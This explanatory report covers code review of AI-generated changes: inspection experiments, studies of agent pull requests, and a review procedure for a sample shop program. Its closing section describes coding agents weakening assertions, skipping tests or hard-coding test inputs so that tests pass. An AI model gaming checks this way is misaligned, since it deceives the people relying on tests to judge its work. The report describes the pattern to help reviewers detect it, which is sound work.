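With every technique, about a third of the reports were false.

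The p-value for the difference in faults found was 0.088, so the checklist's lead could be due to chance. Dunsmore, Roper and Wood (2003), in *Practical Code Inspection Techniques for Object-Oriented Systems*, concluded that the checklist was the most effective overall, but that systematic reading seemed to deal better with delocalised faults. The second conclusion is weaker because it appears to rest on a count of the delocalised faults that more than 60% of the readers found, without a significance test.

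Missing code was hard to find with all three techniques. This is a problem when reviewing repairs, because if a repair drops a condition, such as the 100-character limit on addresses, the remaining code doesn't look wrong. A diff at least shows the deleted line.

Dunsmore's thesis recommends that teams combine at least two techniques. That seems sensible because the use case can reveal a wrong total that the checklist misses, and the checklist covers methods that no use case reaches.

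### The same code with professional readers

McMeekin, von Konsky and colleagues gave the code with 14 faults to 36 students and 26 professionals in *The Significance of Participant Experience when Evaluating Software Inspection Techniques* (2009). They kept the use-case technique, used a combined checklist, and replaced systematic reading with usage-based reading, a version of use-case reading in which reviewers start with the use cases that matter most to users. In an earlier trial on design documents, reviewers using this technique had found significantly more faults than those using a checklist.

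| Technique | Students: all faults | Students: delocalised (of 8) | Students: false reports | Professionals: all faults | Professionals: delocalised (of 8) | Professionals: false reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage-based | 3.4 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 5.2 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Checklist | 3.2 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 5.6 | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| Use case | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 0.0 |

The techniques did not differ significantly in either group. Experience mattered more, with professionals finding significantly more faults of both kinds and making significantly fewer false reports overall. The exception in the table, 1.1 false reports with usage-based reading, comes mostly from one person who made eight.

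These averages also provide a second test of whether delocalised faults are harder to find. Across all techniques, professionals found about 33% of the delocalised faults and 40% of the others, while students found about 20% of each. The large gap in the first experiment does not appear here, but this may be because the delocalised faults were easier to find this time.

The professionals still found fewer faults than the Strathclyde students, who averaged 7.3 with a checklist. Those students had attended training sessions and knew the system, while the professionals were seeing it for the first time. Familiarity with a program may help reviewers as much as several years of experience, though the comparison is loose because the checklists were not identical.

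Eight of the professionals said the task would have been easier with a programming editor, which lets readers jump from a call to the method it runs. They also thought the checklist was restrictive and drew attention to the structure of the code rather than the business rules, even though checklist readers found the most faults.

Other results are somewhat more favourable to guided reading. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, cite a 2004 experiment by Abdelnabi and colleagues in which systematic reading increased the number of faults found per hour. Cooper (2010), in *Empirical Investigations Supporting an Extensible, Theoretical Approach to Understanding Software Inspections*, suggests that experiments disagree partly because most techniques ignore differences between readers, and guidance that helps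 one person may affect another differently.

### Change size and working memory

In most companies, reviewers now read diffs instead of whole classes. Baum and colleagues had 50 people, nearly all of them professional developers, review three changes to jEdit, an open-source text editor written in Java. The first change was small and the other two were much larger. Reviewers found 59% of the faults in the small change but only 35% in the large ones.

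Both the small change and one of the large ones contained calls with two arguments in the wrong order. In the small change, a method expected a column's old position and then its new one, but the call passed them in reverse. Of the 50 reviewers, 76% noticed the fault. In the large change, only 32–40% found each of the two similar faults. ChatGPT's repairs caused the same kind of mismatch when they changed the order of a method's parameters.

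Everyone reviewed the small change first, so tiredness may explain some of the difference. It probably isn't the main reason, because the swapped arguments were about as hard to find in the second large review as in the first.

The averages for each change show how size and delocalisation may interact:

| Change | Lines shown | Delocalised faults found | Other faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 31 | 76% (one fault) | 50% (two faults) |
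| Large A | 490 | 35% (two faults) | 35% (seven faults) |
| Large B | 233 | 21% (three faults) | 41% (seven faults) |

In the small change, the two halves of the delocalised fault were close together, and reviewers found it more often than the other faults. A fault that involves two classes may be no harder to find than any other if the reader can see both places at once. However, the table includes only six delocalised faults, and they differ in more than the distance between their halves.

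Baum and colleagues also tested working memory, the ability to hold information in mind briefly while using it. Forty-five reviewers remembered letters while doing arithmetic. Their scores correlated with the number of delocalised faults they found (0.24 on a scale from −1 to 1) but not with the number of other faults (−0.01). A good working memory seemed to be necessary for finding many delocalised faults, but not all reviewers who had one found many.

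Time spent reviewing correlated more strongly, at 0.44, with the number of delocalised faults found. This doesn't prove that slower reading causes better results, since motivated reviewers may both take longer and read more carefully. The result is still encouraging, because reviewers can take more time or write notes, whereas they can do little to improve their working memory.

The experiment also varied the order of the changed parts, either placing related parts next to each other (a good order) or separating them (a bad order). In one comparison, with files kept whole, the median reviewer found 8.7 faults an hour with the good order and 5.5 with the bad one. But only 18 people took part in that comparison, and neither this difference nor the others were statistically significant.

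### First and last in the diff

Review tools such as GitHub usually list files alphabetically, and many reviewers read them in that order. According to Bacchelli (2022), more than half of reviews began with the first file shown, and almost 40% of reviewers' moves were to the next file in the list.

Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, tested whether the order of files affects what reviewers find. They gave 106 people, mostly software developers, a code change of five short Java files with one fault in the first file and another in the last. They swapped those two files for about half of the participants.

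One fault was a missed boundary case. Customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should have received a discount, but the code checked for levels above 2. When the file with this fault came first, 34 of 56 reviewers (61%) found it, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when the file came last. The other fault was a missing `break` statement, which let the program run on into the wrong case. Reviewers found it 52% of the time when its file came first and 43% when it came last, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On average, the first file was on screen for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Over 70% of participants thought the position of the files had not affected them.

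Neither fault was delocalised, and Fregnan and colleagues deliberately kept the two files independent of each other. The experiment therefore shows that reviewers lose attention towards the end of a review, not that they struggle to connect classes. In a real diff, a reviewer may face both problems when `Coupon` is near the top of the file list and the code that uses it is near the bottom.

Project histories show a similar pattern in reviewers' comments. Fregnan and colleagues studied 219,476 pull requests and found that files listed later received fewer comments, even after accounting for factors such as the number of changed lines. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) analysed 330,343 pull requests with more than one file. The odds that a given file would receive any comment fell by about 8.7% with each extra file, so ten extra files would reduce them by about 60%.

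They also looked for later bug fixes, and found one in the next change to 56.7% of the files in first position and 61.5% of those in position 30. This is weak evidence that a file's position affects whether reviewers miss its faults, because the effect is tiny and the method is indirect. It counts a file as faulty if the next pull request that changes it includes a commit with a word such as "fix" or "error", which probably explains why more than half of all the files count as faulty.

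Checklists have had mixed results in this kind of review too. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), a survey of research, concludes that they help in complex reviews but may make simpler ones worse. In one experiment, 67 Java developers reviewed the same three changes to jEdit, two large and one small. An ordinary checklist seemed to help with one of the large changes, while a version that led reviewers through each class and method helped with the small one. Most of the developers had little experience of review and found few faults under any condition, so the experiment doesn't establish which kind of checklist is better.

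### From short Java programs to a model's diff

The exact detection rates probably don't carry over to code written by a model. Researchers planted most of the faults, and planted many, such as ten in 200 lines in the first experiment. A reviewer who has just found three faults has good reason to look for a fourth, but one who has read several hundred correct lines may stop paying attention. Most of the experiments also prevented reviewers from running the code, whereas a user who runs the shop program with a coupon will notice a negative total without reading any code.

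Expert reviewers may also work differently from students. *Code Review Comprehension* (2025) observed reviewers recommended as excellent and found that they read real changes opportunistically instead of following a fixed procedure. With a good code editor, they can go straight from a method to everything that calls it.

The effect of size is more likely to carry over to model-written code, since it comes from limits on reviewers' attention and memory that don't depend on who wrote the code. At 150 lines an hour, the rate in the first experiment, a 1,500-line diff would take ten hours to read. Students found little after the first hour. Few people will spend ten hours on a change that an agent made in minutes, so most will skim it or read only part of it.

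In some ways, a model's diff is harder to review than anything in these experiments. The Strathclyde students had built a version of the library system themselves, while someone who has a model write a shop program may never have read its classes. The diff can also leave out code needed to find a fault. In the jEdit experiment, reviewers could find every fault from the code they were given. But when the repair moved `add_to_cart()` from `ShoppingCart` to `User`, it broke a call in `EcommerceApp`. The repair didn't change `EcommerceApp`, so the diff didn't show the call.

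Smaller diffs are easier to read, but it matters where a change is split. A reviewer who reads `Coupon` on Monday and `EcommerceApp` on Thursday has a good chance of missing the wrong discount both times, even though each review is short and easy.

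## How do people review model-written code at work, and what gets past them?

Developers say they trust model-written code less than a colleague's, but most of them check it in much the same way. When there is too much to read, they take shortcuts, such as approving a change because its tests pass. In mid-2025, most pull requests from agents in popular open-source projects had no visible human review. In one comparison, merged code from agents needed a fix somewhat more often than human code, but in another, maintainers reverted one agent's changes about half as often as people's. The fix and revert rates leave out faults that nobody has noticed yet.

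### Human code with a false label

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested whether people read code differently when they believe a model wrote it. They gave 32 practitioners, who averaged seven years in the industry, four Python files of about 77 lines each to review as pull requests. Participants had up to ten minutes per file. In two of the files, a comment marked one or two pieces of code as the work of an AI tool and quoted the prompt. The tool didn't exist, and people had written all the code before October 2021. The researchers rotated the labels so that some participants saw a given piece labelled and others saw it unlabelled.

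An eye tracker recorded how long each participant's eyes rested on the code and how far they jumped between rests. Short jumps suggest line-by-line reading, and long ones suggest skimming. With the label, participants spent about 5 seconds longer on six lines of nested conditions, which took 15 seconds without it. On a more complex 25-line piece they spent 15 seconds longer, an increase of 60%. The label made almost no difference to the time spent on very short pieces, and it didn't change the length of the jumps.

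Khojah and colleagues conclude that reviewers took more time without being more thorough. The second half doesn't clearly follow, because someone who read the same lines twice, with the same small jumps, would produce this pattern. In the jEdit experiment, reviewers who took longer tended to find more delocalised faults.

In interviews afterwards, 20 of the 32 participants said they had judged all the code by the same criteria. The other 12 had changed what they looked for. Those who trusted AI more expected untidy code and checked its style, while those who trusted it less checked its logic. Fourteen participants used the prompt in the label, and seven of them at least sometimes checked the code against it as they would against a requirement. This check could expose a dropped condition, such as the 100-character limit on addresses, if the prompt includes that condition.

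The experiment can't show how many model-written faults reviewers find. The researchers planted faults in the files but didn't count how many were noticed, and they told the participants that nobody would assess their performance. A model's own faults may also look different from planted ones. Each file stood alone, so the experiment didn't test whether reviewers notice mismatches between files.

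*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a larger survey of 239 practitioners, had findings similar to those of the interviews. Most respondents said they started with less trust in AI-written pull requests and gave more weight to the size of the change and the expertise of the person who had prompted the agent. They described largely the same checks for AI-written and human-written code. These findings are based on what practitioners said about their own reviews, not on observation.

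### How developers decide what to read

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. All of them used agents for work at least weekly, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked and did most of their checking afterwards. Some read everything, including one who approved "every single line" because colleagues would ask in meetings how the code worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype.

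Between these extremes, the developers relied on signs that a change was probably fine. The example faults in the last column come from the online shop, not the interviews.

| Sign | What developers take it to mean | A fault that could get past them |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's plan makes sense | The code follows the plan | `Coupon` returns 10 where `EcommerceApp` expects 0.10, a detail too small for the plan |
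| The tests pass | The code is correct | `checkout()` accepts an address of 101 characters, which no test tries |
| A quick look at the summary, the method names or a diagram reveals nothing odd | Nothing important is wrong or missing | `EcommerceApp` still calls a method that the agent moved to another class |
| Code in an unfamiliar language or library looks plausible | The agent knows the subject better than they do | A library call that only an experienced user would recognise as wrong |

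One developer, who had known the programming language Go for about a month, reviewed every line of a feature written in it and shipped the feature because the code "looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two agents and trusted the result more when they agreed. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because two models can miss the same faults, as Opus and Haiku may have done when they reviewed the Django patches.

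The developers also used failing tests to decide which parts to examine. They suspected that the agent had lost track of the task when a run or conversation was unusually long. One developer began a review with the main features the agent had changed and left the smaller edits for later. These cues are useful, but they help little with a fault that the agent introduced quickly, in a minor edit, without failing a test or expressing any doubt.

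Careful reading takes much longer when the code goes through several repairs. Developers felt they had to review the whole change again after each one, because the agent might have altered something else. At the Strathclyde students' 150 lines an hour, rereading a 300-line change after each of five repairs would add ten hours. That is probably why people look at the test results instead.

Dhanorkar and colleagues argue that such shortcuts are necessary adaptations rather than laziness. Their interviews show that experienced developers use them, but not how often or how many faults the developers miss as a result. The participants also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which are easier to check.

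### Pull requests that no person visibly reviewed

Most of the field evidence comes from AIDev, a collection of more than 900,000 GitHub pull requests, most of them by five agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined the agents' pull requests in projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, and compared agents with people in the projects where the data included both.

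| | Agents, all projects | Agents, shared projects | People, shared projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Reviews by AI agents only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Some visible human participation | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

The 61.4% is the share with no recorded review of any kind, though later papers sometimes cite it as the share without human review. The share without visible human participation was about 84%.

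In the shared projects, people took part in reviews of human and agent code about equally often. The high overall figure comes from the other projects, where about 74% of agents' pull requests had no recorded review. Perhaps in many of these projects one person prompts the agent and merges the result. A maintainer can also read a change carefully and approve it without a comment, which Duma and colleagues could not distinguish from no review at all.

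Agents' and humans' pull requests differed more in what people wrote on them than in how often people took part. In the shared projects, about 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on human pull requests. Most of the rest were classed as human review, a category that ranges from detailed criticism to "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

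The situation has probably changed since then. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tracked a different set of projects. The share of merged agent pull requests that had no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the human-written pull requests' level of about 14% by early 2026.

More changes can get a review while each review becomes more superficial. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than human code depends on whether the person who prompted the agent counts as the code's author or as a reviewer.

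### After the merge

Many pull requests written by agents are merged without revision. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 567 Claude Code pull requests from February to April 2025 with 567 that the same developers had made without an agent. Maintainers merged 83.8% of the agent's pull requests and 91.0% of the others. Of the merged pull requests, 54.9% of the agent's and 58.5% of the others needed no revision. The study counted only revisions made after a pull request was opened, so the agent may already have gone through many rounds of repair.

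The agent and the humans also did different kinds of work. About 19% of the agent's merged pull requests added or changed tests, compared with 5% of the human ones, and the agent did more documentation and restructuring. Mistakes in this kind of work may do less immediate damage than mistakes in a new feature.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found higher odds of a follow-up fix for agents' code, but the absolute difference is small. Over the same period, 3.7% of agents' merged pull requests needed a fix within 30 days, compared with 2.3% of people's, or about 13 more per thousand. Roughly 70% of the pull requests that fixed agents' code came from the agent that wrote it, although a person may have noticed the problem and asked for the repair.

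Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, studied reverts, which undo an earlier change. The data cover 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025, of which people wrote 4,027. The table sets the revert rates beside the rates of follow-up fixes that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found for the same agents:

| Agent | Reverts within 90 days | Follow-up fixes within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
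| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% | 5.5% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% | 3.2% |
| Cursor | 11.4% | 5.2% |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% | 3.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% | 3.7% |

The revert rate for human code was 11.5%. Codex's rate was significantly lower and Devin's significantly higher, while the differences for the other three agents could be due to chance. But Codex, which had the fewest reverts, also had the most follow-up fixes. The two studies used different sets of projects, and the figures for Claude Code are based on only 267 and 63 merged pull requests. Even with these limitations, ranking the agents by either measure alone would be unwise.

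Codex's low revert rate may also be partly due to the projects people used it on. The human pull requests all came from projects that agents also contributed to, but at least 45% of Codex's merged pull requests came from projects with no human pull requests in the comparison. If fewer people check the code in those projects, there are probably fewer people to revert it.

Kraishan also searched the added code for patterns that suggest a security weakness, such as a password written directly into the program. At least one appeared in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. Claude Code was the exception among the agents at 9.5%, but its typical pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for people. Per line of code, the differences between the agents and people were negligible. The scanner in SWE-chat, however, found more vulnerabilities in agent-written code.

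*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with the same number of human ones from the same Python projects. It traced later bug fixes back to the changes that had apparently caused the bugs. By this measure, agents caused bugs about as often as people or slightly less often. But the tracing tool is unreliable: in an earlier evaluation, only 39% of the changes it identified had really caused a bug. Errors on that scale can easily hide a difference between two groups.

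Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite work by Rahman and Shihab in which developers modified agents' code less often than human-written code, but a larger share of the modifications were corrections. The total number of corrections could therefore be higher or lower for agents' code than for human-written code.

### Why these rates don't count missed faults

To judge reviewers by the number of faults fixed after merging, we also need to know how many faults they had a chance to find. Suppose two teams each merge 1,000 pull requests and later have to fix 20 faults that reviewers missed. The first team's pull requests originally had 200 faults, so its reviewers missed 10% of them. The second team's had 25, so its reviewers missed 80%.

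Revisions before the merge give a rough idea of the faults that people catch. Watanabe and colleagues found bug fixes in 47.7% of the revisions they examined. If that holds for all the revised pull requests, someone fixed a bug in about 22% of the merged ones before the merge (0.451 × 0.477). Only 4.5% of agents' merged pull requests had a follow-up fix within a month, so most of the faults noticed early may be found before the merge. The comparison is loose because the samples differ and neither figure includes undetected faults. Automated tests or the developer who prompted the agent may also have caught many of the faults fixed before the merge.

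Follow-up fixes are an especially poor measure of faults between classes. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted a fix only if it edited at least one file from the original pull request. If each class in the shop has its own file, a repair that edits only `EcommerceApp`, where the call to the moved `add_to_cart()` broke, would not count. They applied the same rule to human code, but if agents cause more such faults than people do, the comparison would understate the difference.

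Reverts are an imperfect measure of what reviewers miss, for different reasons. Kraishan looked for commits that touched the original pull request's most-changed file and had messages suggesting a revert. In a frequently edited file, such a commit may undo somebody else's change. The search also misses bad code that a developer rewrites without reverting it. Maintainers can also revert a change that works, for instance because they no longer want the feature.

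Merge rates are an even weaker measure of faults. Maintainers reject code for many reasons, and Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a study in which only 35.7% of agents' rejected pull requests reflected a clear failure by the agent. A merged change may also contain a fault that no user has run into, such as the missing address limit in `checkout()`.

### More code for the same reviewers

Agents let people with little experience submit code that someone else has to check. *Novice Developers Produce Larger Review Overhead for Project Maintainers while Vibe Coding* (Asdaque, Haider and Malik, 2026) analysed 22,953 pull requests from 1,719 people who used coding agents. Pull requests from the least experienced users drew 4.5 times as many review comments as those from the most experienced, stayed open about five times as long and had a 31% lower acceptance rate. Some of this gap would probably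 exist without AI, since newcomers to a project have always needed more help. Agents add a new problem by letting newcomers produce many more pull requests.

Agents' code may take more work to review even when experience isn't the issue. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations by Zhong and colleagues, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026), about 53% of the issues that projects' core developers raised on agents' pull requests were about how easy the code would be to maintain and extend, and 25% were about what it did. Comments on maintainability can slow structural decay, but a long discussion doesn't show that anyone has checked the calculations.

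Reviewers increasingly use AI to cope with the amount of code they have to review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79% of the developers surveyed had used it to understand pull requests or guide their reviews. The survey found no evidence that this eliminates the difficulty of reviewing so much code. But only 1% had no experience of AI review, so the survey mostly compared heavier users with lighter ones, and developers with the most to review may use AI most often. AI review also adds work, since 89% said they check whether AI comments on pull requests are valid.

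Agarwal and colleagues collected practitioners' explanations for what is happening. They sampled 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, used a language model to label the arguments, and worked out by hand how the arguments fit together. The study describes practitioners' opinions without measuring what happens in practice. Some of the writers sell review tools, and a model may have written some of the texts.

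Many writers say agents produce code faster than people can read it, so reviewers start to skim. Several add that polished code makes people less suspicious, and that reviewers can't judge a design when no human author can explain the reasons for it. One describes reviewing by results alone: "We are not reviewing the recipe. We are tasting the dish." Others think suspicion of AI makes reviewers read more closely, which fits the extra time Khojah and colleagues measured.

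The most worrying argument is that shallow reviews make later ones harder. A developer who skims a change to `ShoppingCart` learns less about the class, and is less likely to notice when a later change breaks it. In the tic-tac-toe experiment, students who had used an agent understood their own code less well, which lends this argument some support.

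## How can a reviewer check a program after many repair rounds?

After twenty repair rounds, a reviewer should compare the program with the last version that someone accepted, as well as with the version before the latest repair. The most useful checks after that are to find the callers of every changed method, follow a realistic task through all the classes, and make sure the tests can still fail. Evidence supports some of these steps, but no experiment cited here has tested the whole procedure.

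Reviewers often can't read a whole program closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of about 200 developers, 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with agents' code, and 55% found large or multi-file changes difficult to review. The steps below therefore focus on the places where repairs tend to introduce faults.

| Step | Faults it mainly catches | Time for the shop | Support |
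|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare with the last accepted version | Dropped conditions and other deletions | 2 hours | Practice |
| 2. List changed contracts and find their callers | Broken calls in code that no repair touched | 30 minutes | Practice, with weak evidence for tools |
| 3. Look for duplicated data and methods | Copies that can disagree | 20 minutes | Practice |
| 4. Follow one purchase through the classes | Classes that interpret a value differently | 30 minutes | Experiments, but no clear advantage over a checklist |
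| 5. Run the old tests and compare old and new behaviour | Regressions | 30 minutes | Experiments on small programs |
| 6. Write tests that use several classes together | Mismatches that no old test covers | 1 hour | Mostly practice |
| 7. Check the tests themselves | Weakened tests and code that only satisfies the tests | 30 minutes | Good evidence for mutation testing |

The times are guesses for a shop program of a few hundred lines. A reviewer with only an hour should probably run the old tests, check the callers and trace one purchase through the program.

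### Start from the last accepted version

Suppose the user accepted the online shop when it could take orders, then asked for coupons and order tracking, and has now been through twenty repair rounds. With Git, the usual tool for storing versions of code, they can label the accepted version and later list every difference from it:

```
git tag accepted               # on accepting the version
git diff accepted              # twenty rounds later: all changes
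git diff accepted -- tests/    # only the changes to the tests
```

Someone who works in a chat window can save a copy of the folder instead.

A reviewer can find faults that the latest diff doesn't show by comparing the current program with the accepted version. Suppose the round 6 repair rejected blank addresses but dropped the 100-character limit, and round 14 moved the new check into a separate method. The diff for round 20 shows neither change, but the diff from the accepted version still shows the deleted limit.

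The combined diff is also usually shorter than the separate diffs put together, because repairs often rewrite the same lines. If twenty rounds each changed 60 lines but the program now differs from the accepted version by 300, the reviewer reads 300 lines instead of 1,200. At 150 lines an hour, that takes two hours instead of eight.

Faults that were already in the accepted version don't show up as differences. If nobody checked that version properly, the reviewer has to compare each method with the specification, which is manageable for the shop's 14 methods.

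### Changed contracts and their callers

A diff leaves out unchanged code that depends on the changes. The next step is to list every method whose name, parameters, return value, errors or effects have changed, and then find the code that calls it:

| Method | Accepted version | After twenty rounds | What the callers reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ShoppingCart.add_to_cart()` | Adds a product | No longer exists | `EcommerceApp` still calls it |
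| `view_cart()` | Returns every item | Leaves out items that are not in stock | `checkout()` creates incomplete orders |
| `checkout()` | Rejects addresses over 100 characters | Accepts any length | The code that prints address labels has no limit of its own |
| `Order()` | Takes a list of items | Takes a list or a cart | Two callers pass a list and one passes a cart |

A static type checker can find some broken calls without running the program. It works out what type of value each name holds and reports operations that the type doesn't support. In Python it often needs help from type hints, which are notes in the code about the expected types:

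```python
class EcommerceApp:
    def __init__(self) -> None:
        self.users: dict[str, User] = {}

    def add_to_cart(self, username: str, product: Product, quantity: int) -> None:
        user = self.users[username]
        user.cart.add_to_cart(product, quantity)   # reported as an error
```

A checker such as Pyright can use the hint on `users` to infer that `user` is a `User` and report that the user's cart no longer has this method. Without the hint, Pyright can't infer the type of `user` and reports nothing. No checker will flag a coupon that returns 10 instead of 0.10, since both are valid numbers.

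Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, ran type checkers on Python code from six models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3. One of them, Pyright, caught between 16% and 82% of the faulty answers, depending on the model and the set of tasks. It also raised many false alarms, and on one set of tasks only about a third of the GPT-4 answers it flagged were wrong. These models are old and the tasks mostly concerned calls to libraries, so the rates could be different for calls between a program's own classes. Still, a check takes seconds, so it is worth running one after every round.

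Change-impact analysis estimates which parts of a program a change could affect, usually by following calls, imports and inheritance from the changed code. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that doing this by hand requires a mental model of the entire execution flow, which overwhelms reviewers. For the shop, the table of contracts is a manageable substitute.

The tool in *TDAD* uses a map of a project's code and tests to automatically rank the tests that a change could break. It puts tests that exercise the changed code directly first, then tests that reach it through up to three calls, and ranks tests that only import the changed file lower. Qwen3-Coder 30B, a small open model, broke 155 existing tests while working on 100 real issues with this map, and 562 without it.

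The agent broke 407 fewer tests with the map than without it, but two issues account for 390 of that difference. In one of them, the agent with the map avoided breaking tests only because it produced no patch. The share of patches that broke at least one test was 30% without the map and 33% with it. Giving the agent a map is sensible, but the experiment is weak evidence that doing so prevents regressions in general.

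### Two places that do the same job

The reviewer can look for duplicates by briefly describing what each field holds and what each method does, without using its name, and then checking any descriptions that match. In the shop, `User.items` and `ShoppingCart.items` might both be described as "products the customer has picked", because one repair gave `User` its own list. Two methods might both "work out the discount", one to display the cart and one to charge the customer.

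A reviewer can quickly test duplicated data by changing it through one copy and reading it through the other. If the customer removes a laptop from the cart and `User.items` still contains it, the duplicate is already a fault. If both lists change correctly, the program works for now, but the next repair may update only one of them.

Tools can find copied lines, but they are less likely to detect two methods that do the same job with different code. There is no direct evidence that searching for duplicates finds more faults than ordinary reading. The best reason to search for duplicates is that models create them, like the ad hoc lists that Hyun and colleagues found.

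### One purchase from start to finish

The reviewer now follows a purchase through the code, writing down the expected result of each call before looking at what the code does. The customer buys two laptops at $1,000 each with a 10% coupon, because buying one laptop without a coupon would not reveal faults in how the shop handles quantities or discounts.

| Call | Expected | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
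| `EcommerceApp.add_to_cart("ada", laptop, 2)` | Two laptops in the cart | Stops with an `AttributeError` |
| `view_cart()` | Two laptops | Returns two laptops if they are in stock |
| `coupon.discount()` | A discount of 10% | Returns 10 |
| `total_after_discount(2000, coupon)` | 1,800 dollars | Returns 2,000 × (1 − 10) = −18,000 dollars |
| `Order(items, total, address)` | An order for 1,800 dollars | Stores the negative total without complaint |

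After the first failure, it helps to assume the call worked and continue, because the other faults lie further along the path. If run, the program would stop at the `AttributeError` and show nothing about the coupon.

In experiments, reviewers who followed use cases found no more faults than those with a checklist, so this step can't replace the others. Following a second path, such as one where a customer enters an invalid address and tries again, would also cover some of the error handling.

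### Old tests and old behaviour

Next, the reviewer runs all the tests from the accepted version on the current code. The reviewer uses the old copies because a repair may have edited the current ones. A failing test is either a regression or the result of a change the user asked for, and only someone who knows the requirements can tell which.

Passing the existing tests is limited evidence that a program is correct, because those tests may not run the changed code. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that existing tests ran only 61.5% of the lines agents had changed in Java projects and 27.0% in Python projects. In both languages, tests missed more than 80% of the error-handling paths. Half of the pull requests that changed the code under test included no changes to the tests, so the agents often didn't fill these gaps.

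Differential testing can reveal regressions that nobody wrote a test for. It runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and reports where the results differ. The old version supplies the expected results, so the reviewer only has to choose inputs or have a program generate them. For the address check in `checkout()`, four inputs are enough:

| Address | Accepted version | Current version |
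|---|---|---|
| Empty | Error | Error |
| A single space | Accepted | Error |
| 100 letters | Accepted | Accepted |
| 101 letters | Error | Accepted |

The user asked for the change in how the program handles a single space. The change in how it handles 101 letters is the regression from round 6, and the reviewer can find it without remembering that the shop ever had a limit. A comparison of whole purchases should leave out details that can differ for good reasons, such as order numbers and times.

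Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, used this method to check changes that should not have affected behaviour. They asked six models, including GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5, to simplify short Python programs or make them faster, then ran the old and new versions on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs each. Depending on the model, 19–35% of the new versions gave a different result from the original for at least one input.

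Of the 933 versions that behaved differently, 202 (22%) still passed all the existing tests. These 202 were about 6% of all the versions that Dristi and Dwyer could compare. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but they have more opportunities to make them in programs with many classes.

Differential testing can't find a fault that is in both versions. It also helps little with coupons, because the accepted version didn't have them.

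### New tests that use real classes

New features need new tests, and the most valuable ones use several classes together. Many tests replace the other classes with mocks, which are stand-in objects that return whatever the test tells them to. Mocks make tests fast and simple, but they can also hide exactly the kind of fault this review is looking for:

```python
# Passes: the stand-in returns what EcommerceApp expects
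def test_total_with_mock():
    coupon = Mock()
    coupon.discount.return_value = 0.10
    assert EcommerceApp().total_after_discount(2000, coupon) == 1800

# Fails: the real coupon leads to a total of -18,000
def test_total_with_real_coupon():
    coupon = Coupon(10)
    assert EcommerceApp().total_after_discount(2000, coupon) == 1800
```

Agents seem to use mocks more than people do. In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026), 36% of agents' commits that changed tests added mocks, compared with 26% of non-agent commits that changed tests. Someone who asks an agent to test how classes interact should therefore tell it to use the real classes.

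Reviewers should also give the model the expected results. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote tests for faulty code in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, only 2.4–4.8% of them revealed the fault. In one case, the planted fault made an ordinary call raise an error, and the model wrote a test that required the error. Under the specification, the two laptops should cost 1,800 dollars, so a test that expects that total will fail until someone repairs the coupon.

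### Tests that can no longer fail

A repair can make a test pass by changing the test. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes two forms of this problem. The agent may alter how a test judges the result, for example by changing the expected value, removing a check or skipping the test. Or it may leave the test alone and write code that works only for the inputs in the test:

```python
# The test used to require the right total
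assert order.total == 1800
# Now any total will do
assert order.total is not None

# Code written for one test instead of for customers
if username == "test_user":
    return 1
```

A reviewer can find weakened tests by reading the diff of the tests, looking especially for deleted checks and changed numbers. To find code that works only for the values in the tests, the reviewer can search the program for names and values that appear in them, or rerun a test with a different customer and product.

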